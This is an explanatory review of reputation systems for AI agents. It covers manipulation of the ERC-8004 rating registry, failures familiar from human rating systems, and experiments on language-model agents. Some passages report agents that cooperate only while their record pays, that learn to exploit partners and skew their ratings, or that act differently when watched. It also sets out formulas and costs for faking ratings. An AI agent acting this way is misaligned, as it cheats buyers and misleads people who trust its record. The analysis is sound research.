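| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

About 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file and a declared service. The abstract describes these services as live, but Xiong and colleagues counted declarations and did not test whether the services responded. The count may also exclude some working agents, because they accepted a file as valid only if it contained the standard's exact identifier, and a quarter of the agents on Base had a readable file without it.

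Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total. The same description of a trading agent appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC. But bulk registration can be legitimate. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses.

The ratings on Base are harder to explain. About 11,800 of the rated agents there, or 41%, had no registration file, so the registry gave buyers no way to contact them.

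### Four tests of the ratings

Xiong and colleagues then asked whether the plain mean of an agent's ratings could measure trust. The registry met none of the four conditions this requires: the ratings must be comparable, a few hostile raters must not be able to move the mean at will, the ratings must come from real dealings, and manipulation must cost more than it gains.

Raters used the same field for very different things. Ratings for "personality" on BSC seemed to be out of 100, health checks on Ethereum were out of 5, and every "miner-vouch" on Base was a 1, apparently meaning yes. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. People post revenue in this field on purpose. According to SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, programs on the blockchain can't easily add up an agent's payments, so companies that process them can publish the total as feedback.

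The mean of such a mixture is meaningless. Suppose the translation agent has nine ratings of 90, and a monitoring service posts a 1 to confirm that it is reachable. The mean falls to 81.1. If the tenth entry is instead $1,600 in revenue, the mean rises to 241. A buyer can request only the ratings with a particular tag, but raters don't agree on what the tags mean. Among the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4 and the top quarter started at 86, presumably because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

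A single rating can also move the mean almost anywhere, because the registry accepts values up to 10^38 in either direction. To move the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, a rater submits

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

A single rating of about −155,000 would take the most-rated agent's mean from 99.9 to zero. Additional honest ratings wouldn't protect it, because the value needed grows in proportion to their number, and the agent would need at least 10^36 ratings before that value exceeded the limit on a rating's value.

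Even if ratings were limited to a range of 0 to 100, an attacker could raise an agent's mean rating from *m* to *t* by adding *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up, where *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to ratings that seemed to use a hundred-point scale. The median agent on each chain needed one perfect rating to reach a mean of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

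Damaging a good record is easier than improving a mediocre one. An agent with 20 ratings that average 85 needs ten ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. If an agent's 20 ratings average 95, a competitor can bring the average below 90 with two zeros.

In the third test, which concerned evidence, 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum had no declared payment or task, compared with 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an early example. On 30 January, somebody gave agent 14645 an 80 with the comment that "they've standardized agent interactions". The record doesn't mention a job, and the comment sounds more like praise for ERC-8004 than for the agent. Another record on QuickNode, from 34 minutes later, gives the same agent an 84 and calls its feedback helpful, again without mentioning a job.

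Raters might have paid for services without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues looked for any transfer on Base of the kind that x402 uses for USDC. Only 6.2% of raters had sent one during the study period, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings. The check would miss people who paid in some other way or used a free service, so it doesn't show that the other 94.9% of ratings were invented, but a buyer can't tell which of them were real.

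Manipulation was also cheap. The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. One rating was enough to lift the median agent's score to 90, so these were also the median costs of manipulating a score. A thousand false ratings on Base would cost about $2.70, or a little more if each came from a new address.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents to which they could attribute payments, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. That figure doesn't measure an attacker's profit, and $0.70 gives little reason to cheat. But a false rating would cost just as little if it were used to win the $500 translation contract.

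### Raters with the same source of money

A new blockchain address usually can't do anything until somebody sends it money for fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for Sybil attacks by tracing each rater's address to whoever first funded it, then to whoever first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged raters who shared a source of funding, including a source on another chain.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
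|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any such ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Discarding the flagged ratings would leave 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents with none. Among the agents that would still have ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 on BSC, and made almost no difference on Base.

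A shared funder doesn't prove that raters are working together, because thousands of unrelated people may receive their first money from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Xiong and colleagues exclude programs on the blockchain as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges, so some flagged raters may be independent.

The few ratings with proof of payment raise the same doubt. On Base, 669 ratings carried an x402 payment code, and 668 of those payments went into the escrow account of a single marketplace system. The payments were real, but 92.6% of the Base ratings with declared proof of payment came from flagged raters, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The raters may have been paying accomplices, or the marketplace may have put the first money into its customers' wallets, which this method would flag in the same way.

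Still, some of the flagged groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 raters with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These were about 74% of all the ratings on the chain, and nearly three quarters of them were exactly 70. Even if every other flagged rater on BSC were honest, the chain's ratings would mostly reflect one party's activity.

The method can also miss fake raters. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. The main rule does not count programs as funders, so Xiong and colleagues found this group only by tracing the funding transactions separately. An operator could also avoid detection by funding each address from a different exchange account.

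### Raw material for other people's scores

The designers never recommended trusting the plain mean of the ratings. The later draft from Ethereum warns that results are open to Sybil attacks unless the buyer chooses which raters to count, and the launched version requires buyers to supply a list of raters. The designers see their contribution as making feedback public in a common format. They expected other organisations to build scores from it, including scores for the raters. Free-form tags fit this plan because a company can publish uptime, revenue or response times without changing the standard.

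This answers some of the criticism well. If the purchasing agent counts only ratings from a law firm it already trusts, neither the crafted −155,000 nor a thousand fake raters will affect the result. But the average rater on Ethereum had rated only 2.5 agents, so the law firm has probably never rated most of the translators on offer, and the purchasing agent may find no ratings to count.

Outside services could help by reconciling the rating scales and looking for suspicious raters. Helixa already publishes its own score out of 100 for agents on Base. But these services can't recover evidence that raters never supplied. Of about 155,000 ratings on the three chains, only 853 declared a payment or a task, so the registry contains very little of the evidence a careful scoring service would need.

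An agent's rating on one chain also barely predicts its rating on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.05. For the 28 agents with ratings on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14, which is also indistinguishable from zero in a group this small. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes combining an agent's records into one score across all chains. Xiong and colleagues would first make the records on each chain more reliable, because otherwise an operator could buy ratings on the cheapest chain and benefit from them everywhere.

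### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's designers and recommend six changes, none of which they have built or tested. Each has a fairly obvious difficulty:

| Proposed change | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive agents hidden from searches | An operator can keep a useless service online |
| A list of tags, each with a unit, a range and a direction, and one tag for overall ratings | Somebody has to maintain the list |
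| A default score that uses a median or trimmed mean and limits each rater's influence | It can't help an agent that has only one rating |
| A link from each rating to a payment or task that others can verify | Two parties can pay each other and return the money |
| A cost that rises with a rating's influence, such as a deposit that a dishonest rater loses | Honest raters get little from rating and may stop |
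| Limits for each funder or verified identity, not for each address | Customers of one exchange may share a single limit |

Linking ratings to a payment or task would probably help most, because it addresses the shortage of evidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that if the designers think it is too early to require such a link, the registry should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. This would require no extra work from raters, but if buyers started to ignore unsupported ratings, nearly every agent would again have no record.

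Some developers have already made their own fixes. Nuwa, a modified copy of the registry, limits ratings to between 0 and 100, but this helps only people who use that copy.

Other developers want to back the ratings with money. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, the developer of AgentBond describes a system, currently on a test network, in which an agent locks up its own money and a dissatisfied client can receive it. The agent's score depends on completed payments and disputes instead of opinions. An operator could still raise the score by paying its own agent for fake jobs, although the developer argues that nobody can fake it because every entry is a real transaction. AgentBond gives each additional job less weight, which would limit this kind of faking but not prevent it.

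### Changes since May 2026

The registries have grown quickly. ASPERN, a company that sells data about agents and the money they manage, had counted 941,317 registrations by October. Its count may cover more chains than Xiong and colleagues' did, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Only 22% of the registrations had a readable file. When ASPERN contacted 2,579 of the servers that host agents, 683 answered.

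ASPERN also covered 735,701 ratings, 42% of which came from ten addresses. Of 93,000 rated agents, 75,042 had only one rater. For these agents, a median would be no safer than a mean unless the registry also checked who the rater was and whether a job had taken place.

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that most feedback came from ordinary accounts and that agents rarely rated each other. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David doesn't treat this as proof that activity causes a good reputation.

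The Validation Registry could supply the missing evidence, but it was not yet running on the main networks of Ethereum, BSC or Base when Xiong and colleagues revised their study in October. The project's documentation, *erc 8004 contracts*, describes that part of the standard as still under revision. Nillion (2026) announced a validation service in February, but on its own blockchain. In the forum, AgentChain's developers describe another service on a test network, where anyone can challenge an agent's computation and whoever loses the dispute loses a deposit.

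In the thread on *ERC-8004*, the developer of one validator asks that each answer state what kind of check it reports. That developer's validator judges whether a proposed action is wise, and might give a planned trade a 78. Another validator might use 78 for the quality of finished work or for the result of rerunning a program. A buyer using a working Validation Registry would also need to know how strict the validator is, because the published draft lets the agent's owner choose it.

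The Validation Registry's scales could become as confused as the Reputation Registry's. A separate draft standard on Ethereum's website would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100 and let verifiers post their results to the Validation Registry. There, 100 means the agent passed, whereas a risk score of 100 would presumably mean buyers should avoid the agent.

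## Failures known from human reputation systems

Even if every rating in the ERC-8004 registry came from a real customer who had paid for a job, the scores could still mislead buyers, because honest customers often soften their complaints, keep quiet or follow ratings they have already seen. Marketplaces for human work have had these problems for decades, and economists have measured several of them well. There is much less evidence about AI agents, so most of what follows about them is inference.

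### Ratings that keep rising

On one large online labour market, the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%. To test whether the work had improved, Filippas, Horton and Golden (*Reputation Inflation*, 2020) trained a program to predict the stars from the text of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program's prediction rose only to 4.25, so about two thirds of the increase came from lower standards. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

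The employers seem to have disliked harming workers. For a while the market also asked them for a private rating, which it promised not to show anyone. In private, about 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. As low ratings become rarer, four stars starts to look like a complaint, so employers hesitate to give even that.

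In March 2015 the market began publishing averages of the franker private ratings. It updated a worker's average only after five new ratings, so the worker usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Anonymity should have removed most of the fear of retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues attribute much of the inflation to guilt. They also mention that workers may have started telling employers how much the private ratings now mattered.

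High ratings can also make records hard to compare across sites. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that 94% of Airbnb properties had at least 4.5 stars in 2015, compared with 26% of hotels on TripAdvisor. Some of that gap comes from the kind of property. But among properties listed on both sites, 14% more had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor, and a property's ratings on the two sites were only weakly correlated. The Airbnb share had fallen to 91% by 2018, so a site's ratings can be very high even when they are no longer rising.

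Compressed ratings may still help a buyer who knows how to read them. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fits a model to eBay data and finds that, in the model, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy.

Nobody has yet followed AI agents' ratings for long enough to measure inflation. The near-perfect mean rating of ERC-8004's most-rated agent could reflect good service, lenient raters or fake ones. A purchasing agent presumably feels no guilt about giving a low rating, but its developer may have trained it to be agreeable, and some language models are more likely to pass on praise than criticism. Unlike with a human rater, a registry can recalibrate an AI rater, for example by giving it the same ten reference translations every month and correcting its scores if they drift upwards.

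### Fear of a bad rating in return

Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and each rating became public as soon as somebody submitted it. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions under this system. When both sides left a poor rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.8 days after receiving a negative rating, compared with 3.0 days after receiving a positive one.

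On eBay, openly retaliatory ratings made up less than 1.2% of cases in which both sides left a rating. More harm came from buyers who said nothing because they expected retaliation. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, far more than the ratings showed.

They tested two remedies in a laboratory with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose its quality. One version of the market used eBay's rules, another hid ratings until both sides had had the chance to rate, and a third added a rating that only buyers could give. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under eBay's rules and about an 80% chance under either alternative. The buyers-only rating increased the total value that traders obtained by 27%. Hidden ratings increased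 it by 16%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

eBay introduced buyers-only ratings in spring 2007, alongside the old ones. If a buyer left a negative rating under the old system, the seller retaliated 47% of the time. If the buyer gave the lowest marks only in the new, anonymous ratings and left a positive public one, the figure was 0.4%.

Airbnb chose to reveal the guest's and host's reviews at the same time. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports a randomised test in which this increased the rate of reviews with negative text by 12% for guests and 17% for hosts, while guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found no reduction in adverse selection, so more honest reviews did not noticeably help guests avoid bad hosts.

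On ERC-8004, agents have rarely rated each other, which has left little room for retaliation. That could change if the same agents both buy and sell. An operator could program its agent to return every bad rating within seconds, and publish the code to make the threat very believable. Two agents could prevent such retaliation by each publishing a hash of its rating and revealing the rating after a deadline. But a later deadline would give a dishonest agent more time to cheat other buyers while the first complaint was hidden.

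### The influence of the first vote

People who see a high score may raise it further, but a high early score may also reflect good quality. To separate these effects, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site. They randomly chose some comments to receive an invented positive or negative first vote and left the others alone.

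A comment that had received the invented positive vote was 32% more likely to get a positive vote from the next reader, and its final score was 25% higher on average. The negative votes had no lasting effect overall, because some readers followed them and others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). MIT News reports that positive herding appeared in comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT. These votes were opinions about comments, and a buyer with a lawyer's list of wrong clauses may be harder to sway.

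An obvious remedy is to hide the score until people have voted. Reddit lets moderators hide a comment's score for the first hours after it is posted. Hiding scores is harder in a marketplace, because buyers need the score to decide whom to hire and will remember it when they write their own review. A registry could still hide it from a lawyer or other independent reviewer who had no part in choosing the agent.

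AI raters that see a score before giving their own, as in Cairn, could be swayed in the same way. How strongly the score influences the rating is unknown, and agents may lack people's habit of correcting unfair negative votes. Operators have a clear incentive to post a false first rating, because it costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and, if later raters follow it, some of its effect will remain after it is removed.

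### No record, no work

The purchasing agent would probably choose a translator with 400 good jobs over one with none, even if the newcomer were better. The first buyer to hire the newcomer bears the whole loss if the job goes badly. If it goes well, the public rating helps the newcomer and all its later customers. Each buyer therefore prefers to wait for another to go first.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2013), Pallais measured the value of a first job on oDesk, an online labour market. She advertised ten hours of data entry and received 3,767 applications from people asking for at most $3 an hour. She hired 952 of them at random and rated their work. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she hired earned about three times as much as similar applicants she had not hired.

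The rating seems to have mattered more than the job. Workers did no better while other employers could see only that Pallais had hired them, but their results improved as soon as the ratings appeared. She also offered half of the hired workers a detailed comment on their speed and accuracy if they scored at least four out of five. This increased average earnings further, although it hurt workers whose comments were unflattering. Some of the gains could have come at other workers' expense, but total employment rose in the kinds of work the experiment affected most, and Pallais estimates that the benefits exceeded the cost.

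Newcomers could also compensate their first buyer by charging a low price. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few do. In its survey, workers believed that employers would take a low price as a sign of poor quality.

Paying for first reviews has worked less well than paying for first jobs. Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing properties that had no reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, found that the coupons produced more reviews, and harsher ones, but the properties attracted no more bookings and the quality of stays did not improve. In a Platform Papers article of the same title, one of the researchers suggests that the paid reviews, though harsher, were less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones.

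New AI agents are easier to test than new human workers. Pallais had to pay for up to ten hours of each person's time, while a registry could have a new translation agent translate 50 test clauses in minutes for very little money. The registry could therefore afford to test every newcomer, at least for work that somebody can mark cheaply.

### Ninety-nine leaflets and one contract

An operator can build a good record honestly and then spend it. Say a translation agent does 99 product leaflets perfectly at $5 each. It then wins the company's $500 contract, and the operator saves $140 by skipping the second pass. The translation turns out badly. A registry that counts jobs barely registers the failure:

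| | Good jobs, by number | Good jobs, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | 99 of 99 (100%) | $495 of $495 (100%) |
| After one bad contract | 99 of 100 (99%) | $495 of $995 (50%) |
| After five bad contracts | 99 of 104 (95%) | $495 of $2,995 (17%) |

After five bad contracts, the operator has saved $700 and still has a 95% success rate by number of jobs. It can keep that rate indefinitely by doing 20 good leaflets for every bad contract.

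Weighting jobs by value exposes the agent after its first bad contract, but the first victim gets no warning because both columns show 100% until then. That buyer needs to know that the largest job the agent has done well was worth $5. It also helps to know what the operator stands to lose. If each leaflet order earns a profit of $1, the operator would have to lose 140 of them to cancel out the $140 it saved.

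The human evidence shows the motive more clearly than the exact trick. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, quality fell towards zero near the end of the 60 rounds under all three sets of rules, because a good record would soon be worthless. Prices fell too, so buyers expected this, but real buyers rarely know which job a seller intends to be its last.

The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied weights each rating by the value of the job and shows the score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. Both practices make it harder to rely on an old record of small jobs, but value weighting also makes large fake jobs more attractive. After its five bad contracts, the translation agent could bring its score back to 95% with one invented job worth $50,000. If a friend paid for the job and secretly got the money back, it would cost almost nothing.

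### Raters paid by the party they rate

Before 2008, banks that sold bundles of loans to investors chose which agency would rate each bundle and paid for the rating. An agency that was too strict could lose the next deal to a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

Downgrades alone don't prove bias, because house prices fell further than most people had expected. A 2012 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang found stronger evidence by comparing one leading agency's ratings of 916 collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debt cut into safer and riskier slices) with the results of the agency's own model. The agency often granted a larger AAA slice than the model supported, and the bundles where it exceeded the model most later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April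 2007, 91% of the bundles rated AAA met only the agency's standard for AA, one grade lower.

Issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies. A different remedy worked in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. Auditors for roughly half the plants were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

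Agent registries are already repeating the older arrangement. Under the published draft of ERC-8004's Validation Registry, an agent's owner chooses who checks its work. Nobody has yet measured whether this makes checks lenient, but owners would presumably prefer validators that pass everybody. A registry could copy the Gujarat scheme by charging every agent a fee, choosing validators at random and having an expert repeat some of the checks. Peer prediction alone wouldn't be enough, because a seller can offer validators more than the reward for honesty.

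### When concern for reputation makes advice worse

All the failures described above make a record less accurate or less useful. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in *Bad Reputation* (2003) that even an accurate record can do harm by making a competent and well-meaning adviser give bad advice.

Their example is a car mechanic. Half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants the right repair for each customer. A bad one replaces every engine. Customers can look up which repairs a mechanic has done, but never learn which were necessary. Suppose that the right repair is worth $100 to the customer and the wrong one costs $200. The argument then goes like this:

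1. Customers think there is a 55% chance that a certain mechanic is bad. If good mechanics are honest, hiring this one is worth $17.50 on average, so customers would hire.
2. Bad mechanics replace twice as many engines as good ones. One more engine on the record therefore raises the suspicion from 55% to 71%. Hiring would then lose money on average, and nobody would hire the mechanic again. A tune-up, by contrast, would prove that the mechanic is good.
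3. A good mechanic now meets a car that really does need an engine. Doing a tune-up instead costs $300 compared with the right repair, but keeps future customers, each worth $100. With more than three of them in prospect, the mechanic does the tune-up.
4. Customers can work this out. A mechanic who only ever does tune-ups is wrong half the time, which costs the average customer $50, so nobody hires at 55%.
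5. The problem then spreads to mechanics with better reputations. At a suspicion of 40%, one new engine raises it to 57%, where nobody hires, so the same temptation arises at 40%. Repeating the argument brings the level down towards zero.

If customers couldn't see the record, they would hire at 55% and gain $17.50 each. Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss is avoidable when customers have long-run interests too, for instance because the same customer keeps coming back.

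The translation agent could face this problem when it flags doubtful clauses. It owes the client $50 for each wrong clause it didn't flag, so a weak agent has good reason to flag nearly everything. If buyers see only the number of flags, they will take a long list as a sign of a weak agent. A competent agent with an ambiguous contract may then leave out some real doubts. The registry could prevent this by recording how many flags a lawyer agreed with. This example is an inference from the theory, which assumes the adviser cares about future business. An agent's operator probably does, and can instruct the agent accordingly.

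### Speed, copies and automatic evidence

An AI agent's speed makes it much more profitable to build a good record and then cheat. Suppose a lawyer takes three days to review a translation. A human translator who cheats might finish one more contract in that time, while an AI agent could finish 200, saving its operator $28,000 before the first complaint. A registry could reduce the damage by limiting how many unreviewed jobs an agent may have. With a limit of five, the operator would save only $700.

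Copying weakens the 50-clause test for newcomers described earlier. An agent that mistranslates 10% of clauses has about an 11% chance of passing. If its operator enters 20 copies under different names, each tested on different clauses, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The registry would have to limit attempts per operator, which brings back the problem of Sybil attacks. Copying can also spread inflation quickly. If thousands of buyers use the same model as a rater, an update that makes it slightly more generous will raise scores across the market at once.

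Automatic evidence should help most with inflation, retaliation and herding. When a receiving server records a delivery at 25 hours, the record isn't affected by guilt, fear of a bad rating in return or the agent's earlier scores. Such evidence could also give a newcomer a useful record within days. But it covers only what a machine can measure, such as punctuality and whether any clauses are missing. It would do little about conflicts of interest, because an operator that can choose its validator can also choose the automatic test. And if the registry simply counted passes, 99 leaflets delivered on time would still outweigh one ruined contract.

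## Whether reputation changes how AI agents behave

So far, the operator has mostly been the one who gains from cheating and loses from a bad record. Researchers have also tested whether agents themselves behave better when others can find out what they did. In small groups of language models they usually do, but the effect varies a lot between models. The experiments also leave out most of what makes reputation difficult in an open market.

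### Cooperation over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 12 agents played a version of the donation game. Each agent started with 10 units, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could be repaid only by agents other than the recipient. Before deciding, the donor saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what its partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models.

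On average, only the groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative. Those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those running on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in every run. Cooperation failed to grow in two of Claude's five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its holdings, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs, so a small difference at the start may decide how a group ends up. Cooperation in Claude's groups also grew less when donors saw only the recipient's latest act. This fits the older theory, in which an observer has to know whom somebody refused before judging the refusal.

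In another version, donors could pay to destroy some of the recipient's holdings. Having this option helped the Claude groups, whose agents hardly ever used it. Gemini agents punished recipients in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

### Adding reputation and gossip

Vallinder and Hughes gave every group some information about past conduct, so their main results don't show how the same agents would have behaved without it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using a system called RepuNet. They used 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some instructed to favour the group and others to favour themselves. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how it thinks others see it. It can then gossip about the partner and decide whether to deal with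 it again.

The agents played three games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each does better by cheating. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor handed money to a partner, who could keep more than the agreed share of the proceeds. Ren and colleagues ran each game five times and stopped once cooperation had levelled off, so the number of rounds varied. These are the average cooperation rates over the last five rounds:

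| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because it contained few warnings. In the energy game about 90% of it was positive.

The written reputations made a large difference, but it isn't clear why, because the comparison removes both an agent's opinions of others and its description of its own standing. Some of the effect could come simply from asking an agent to think about how others see it, which might work even if nobody acted on the scores.

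Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, also object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents. In their own system, ALIGN, every agent has instructions to pursue only its own long-term gain. They tested it in several games, including a donation game in which no pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor to the whole group, choosing one of five tones that range from praise to criticism. The control groups had the same agents and no gossip. Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models, and each agent decided four times per run whether to help:

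| Model | Helped, without gossip | Helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These figures are for a game with no fixed end. In theory, selfish players never cooperate if they know which round is the last. A good reputation is worth nothing in the last round, so no one cooperates then. That makes reputation worthless in the round before, and so on back to the start. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept helping.

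When agents could gossip and their interactions had no fixed end, the reasoning models helped 85% of the time on average and the chat models helped 87% of the time. Reasoning therefore seems to have made models more responsive to incentives without making them more generous. If that holds in real markets, a capable agent may protect its record while it expects more business and stop as soon as it expects none.

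Zhu and colleagues also added attackers. When one agent always refused to help, the others gradually stopped helping it. Two colluding agents praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else, but with most models they still earned less than the honest agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the two numbers, and several models did worse even when they had one.

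However, the conditions strongly favoured reputation. Every message reached the whole group for free, so the chance of knowing something about a partner's record was close to 1, far above the threshold for cooperation in most markets.

### Learning what a good name is worth

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reputation, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that some models' training data may include particular games more often than others'. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could learn the value of a good reputation from its own rewards. Their learner consists of small neural networks that start with no information about whether a high rating is good.

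This is hard to learn by trial and error. Helping costs something immediately, while the reward comes later, from a different party, and only because somebody else gave a good rating in between. Lin and colleagues' learner therefore watches how the others rate and respond to each other, builds a model of each of them, and calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later income. For the shortest such chain, the gain from helping slightly more is roughly

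−*c* + *b* × (rise in its reputation) × (extra help that a higher reputation brings).

Suppose the cost *c* is 1 and the benefit *b* is 5. If a unit of help raises the learner's reputation by 0.5, and each unit of reputation later brings 0.6 units of help, the gain is −1 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.5, and the learner helps more. If each unit of reputation brings only 0.3 units of help, the gain is −0.25 and the learner helps less. For the learner to help more, the product of the two effects has to exceed *c* / *b*, just as the chance of knowing the record did in the simplest donation game. The full method also adds up longer chains, in which one agent's reputation affects how it treats a second agent, and so affects the second agent's reputation.

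In the main test, the learner faced one opponent that never helped and another that helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner reached 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as their benchmark for full cooperation. The two standard methods they show for comparison ended up helping almost nobody, whatever the partner's record. When no pair could meet twice, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark. It still used partners' records when deciding whom to help, but it gave everyone the same rating.

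The agent's only goal was its own income, and its ratings of others served that goal too. It learned to rate the second opponent in a way that kept that opponent willing to help. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version with two other opponents, it also learned to exploit partners in good standing for the highest possible payoff. So an agent that learns to value its reputation won't necessarily become honest, and it may become a less reliable rater.

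### What the researchers held fixed

In all these experiments, a name referred to the same agent for as long as others could respond to its record. Nobody replaced an agent's model halfway through a game, sold its name or hijacked it, and no agent could return under a new name after cheating. Vallinder and Hughes did replace agents, but openly and only between generations. The opponents in Lin and colleagues' tests never changed their strategies. RepuNet had selfish agents but no organised attackers, and ALIGN's tests had one or two. Cairn's simulations had many more liars, but they followed fixed scripts, so they couldn't respond to their scores.

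The agents also had no operators. An operator might tell a translation agent to protect its record, or to finish as many jobs as possible this week and ignore complaints. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more or less influenced by reputation.

The experiments show that reputation can change what a language model does when the model has information about it and an incentive to respond. Hu and colleagues accept that RepuNet worked, but argue that it worked because the researchers supplied the conditions that an open market lacks.

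### Eight conditions that agents may not meet

The full version of their argument lists eight things that a reputation system needs, and gives a reason why agents built on language models fail each one:

| Condition | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The rated party persists | An operator can swap any part behind an unchanged name |
| Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour | Its persona drifts, and developers update models without notice |
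| The same parties keep interacting | A different agent may answer to the name next time |
| The party and its community both remember | Others can wipe, edit or poison an agent's memory |
| Others can observe its behaviour | It may behave differently when it thinks somebody is watching |
| A bad reputation hurts it | It has no body or feelings, and its weights don't change after a bad review |
| A new identity is expensive | Copying an agent costs almost nothing |
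| Others learn from its punishment | Each agent sees only its own conversation |

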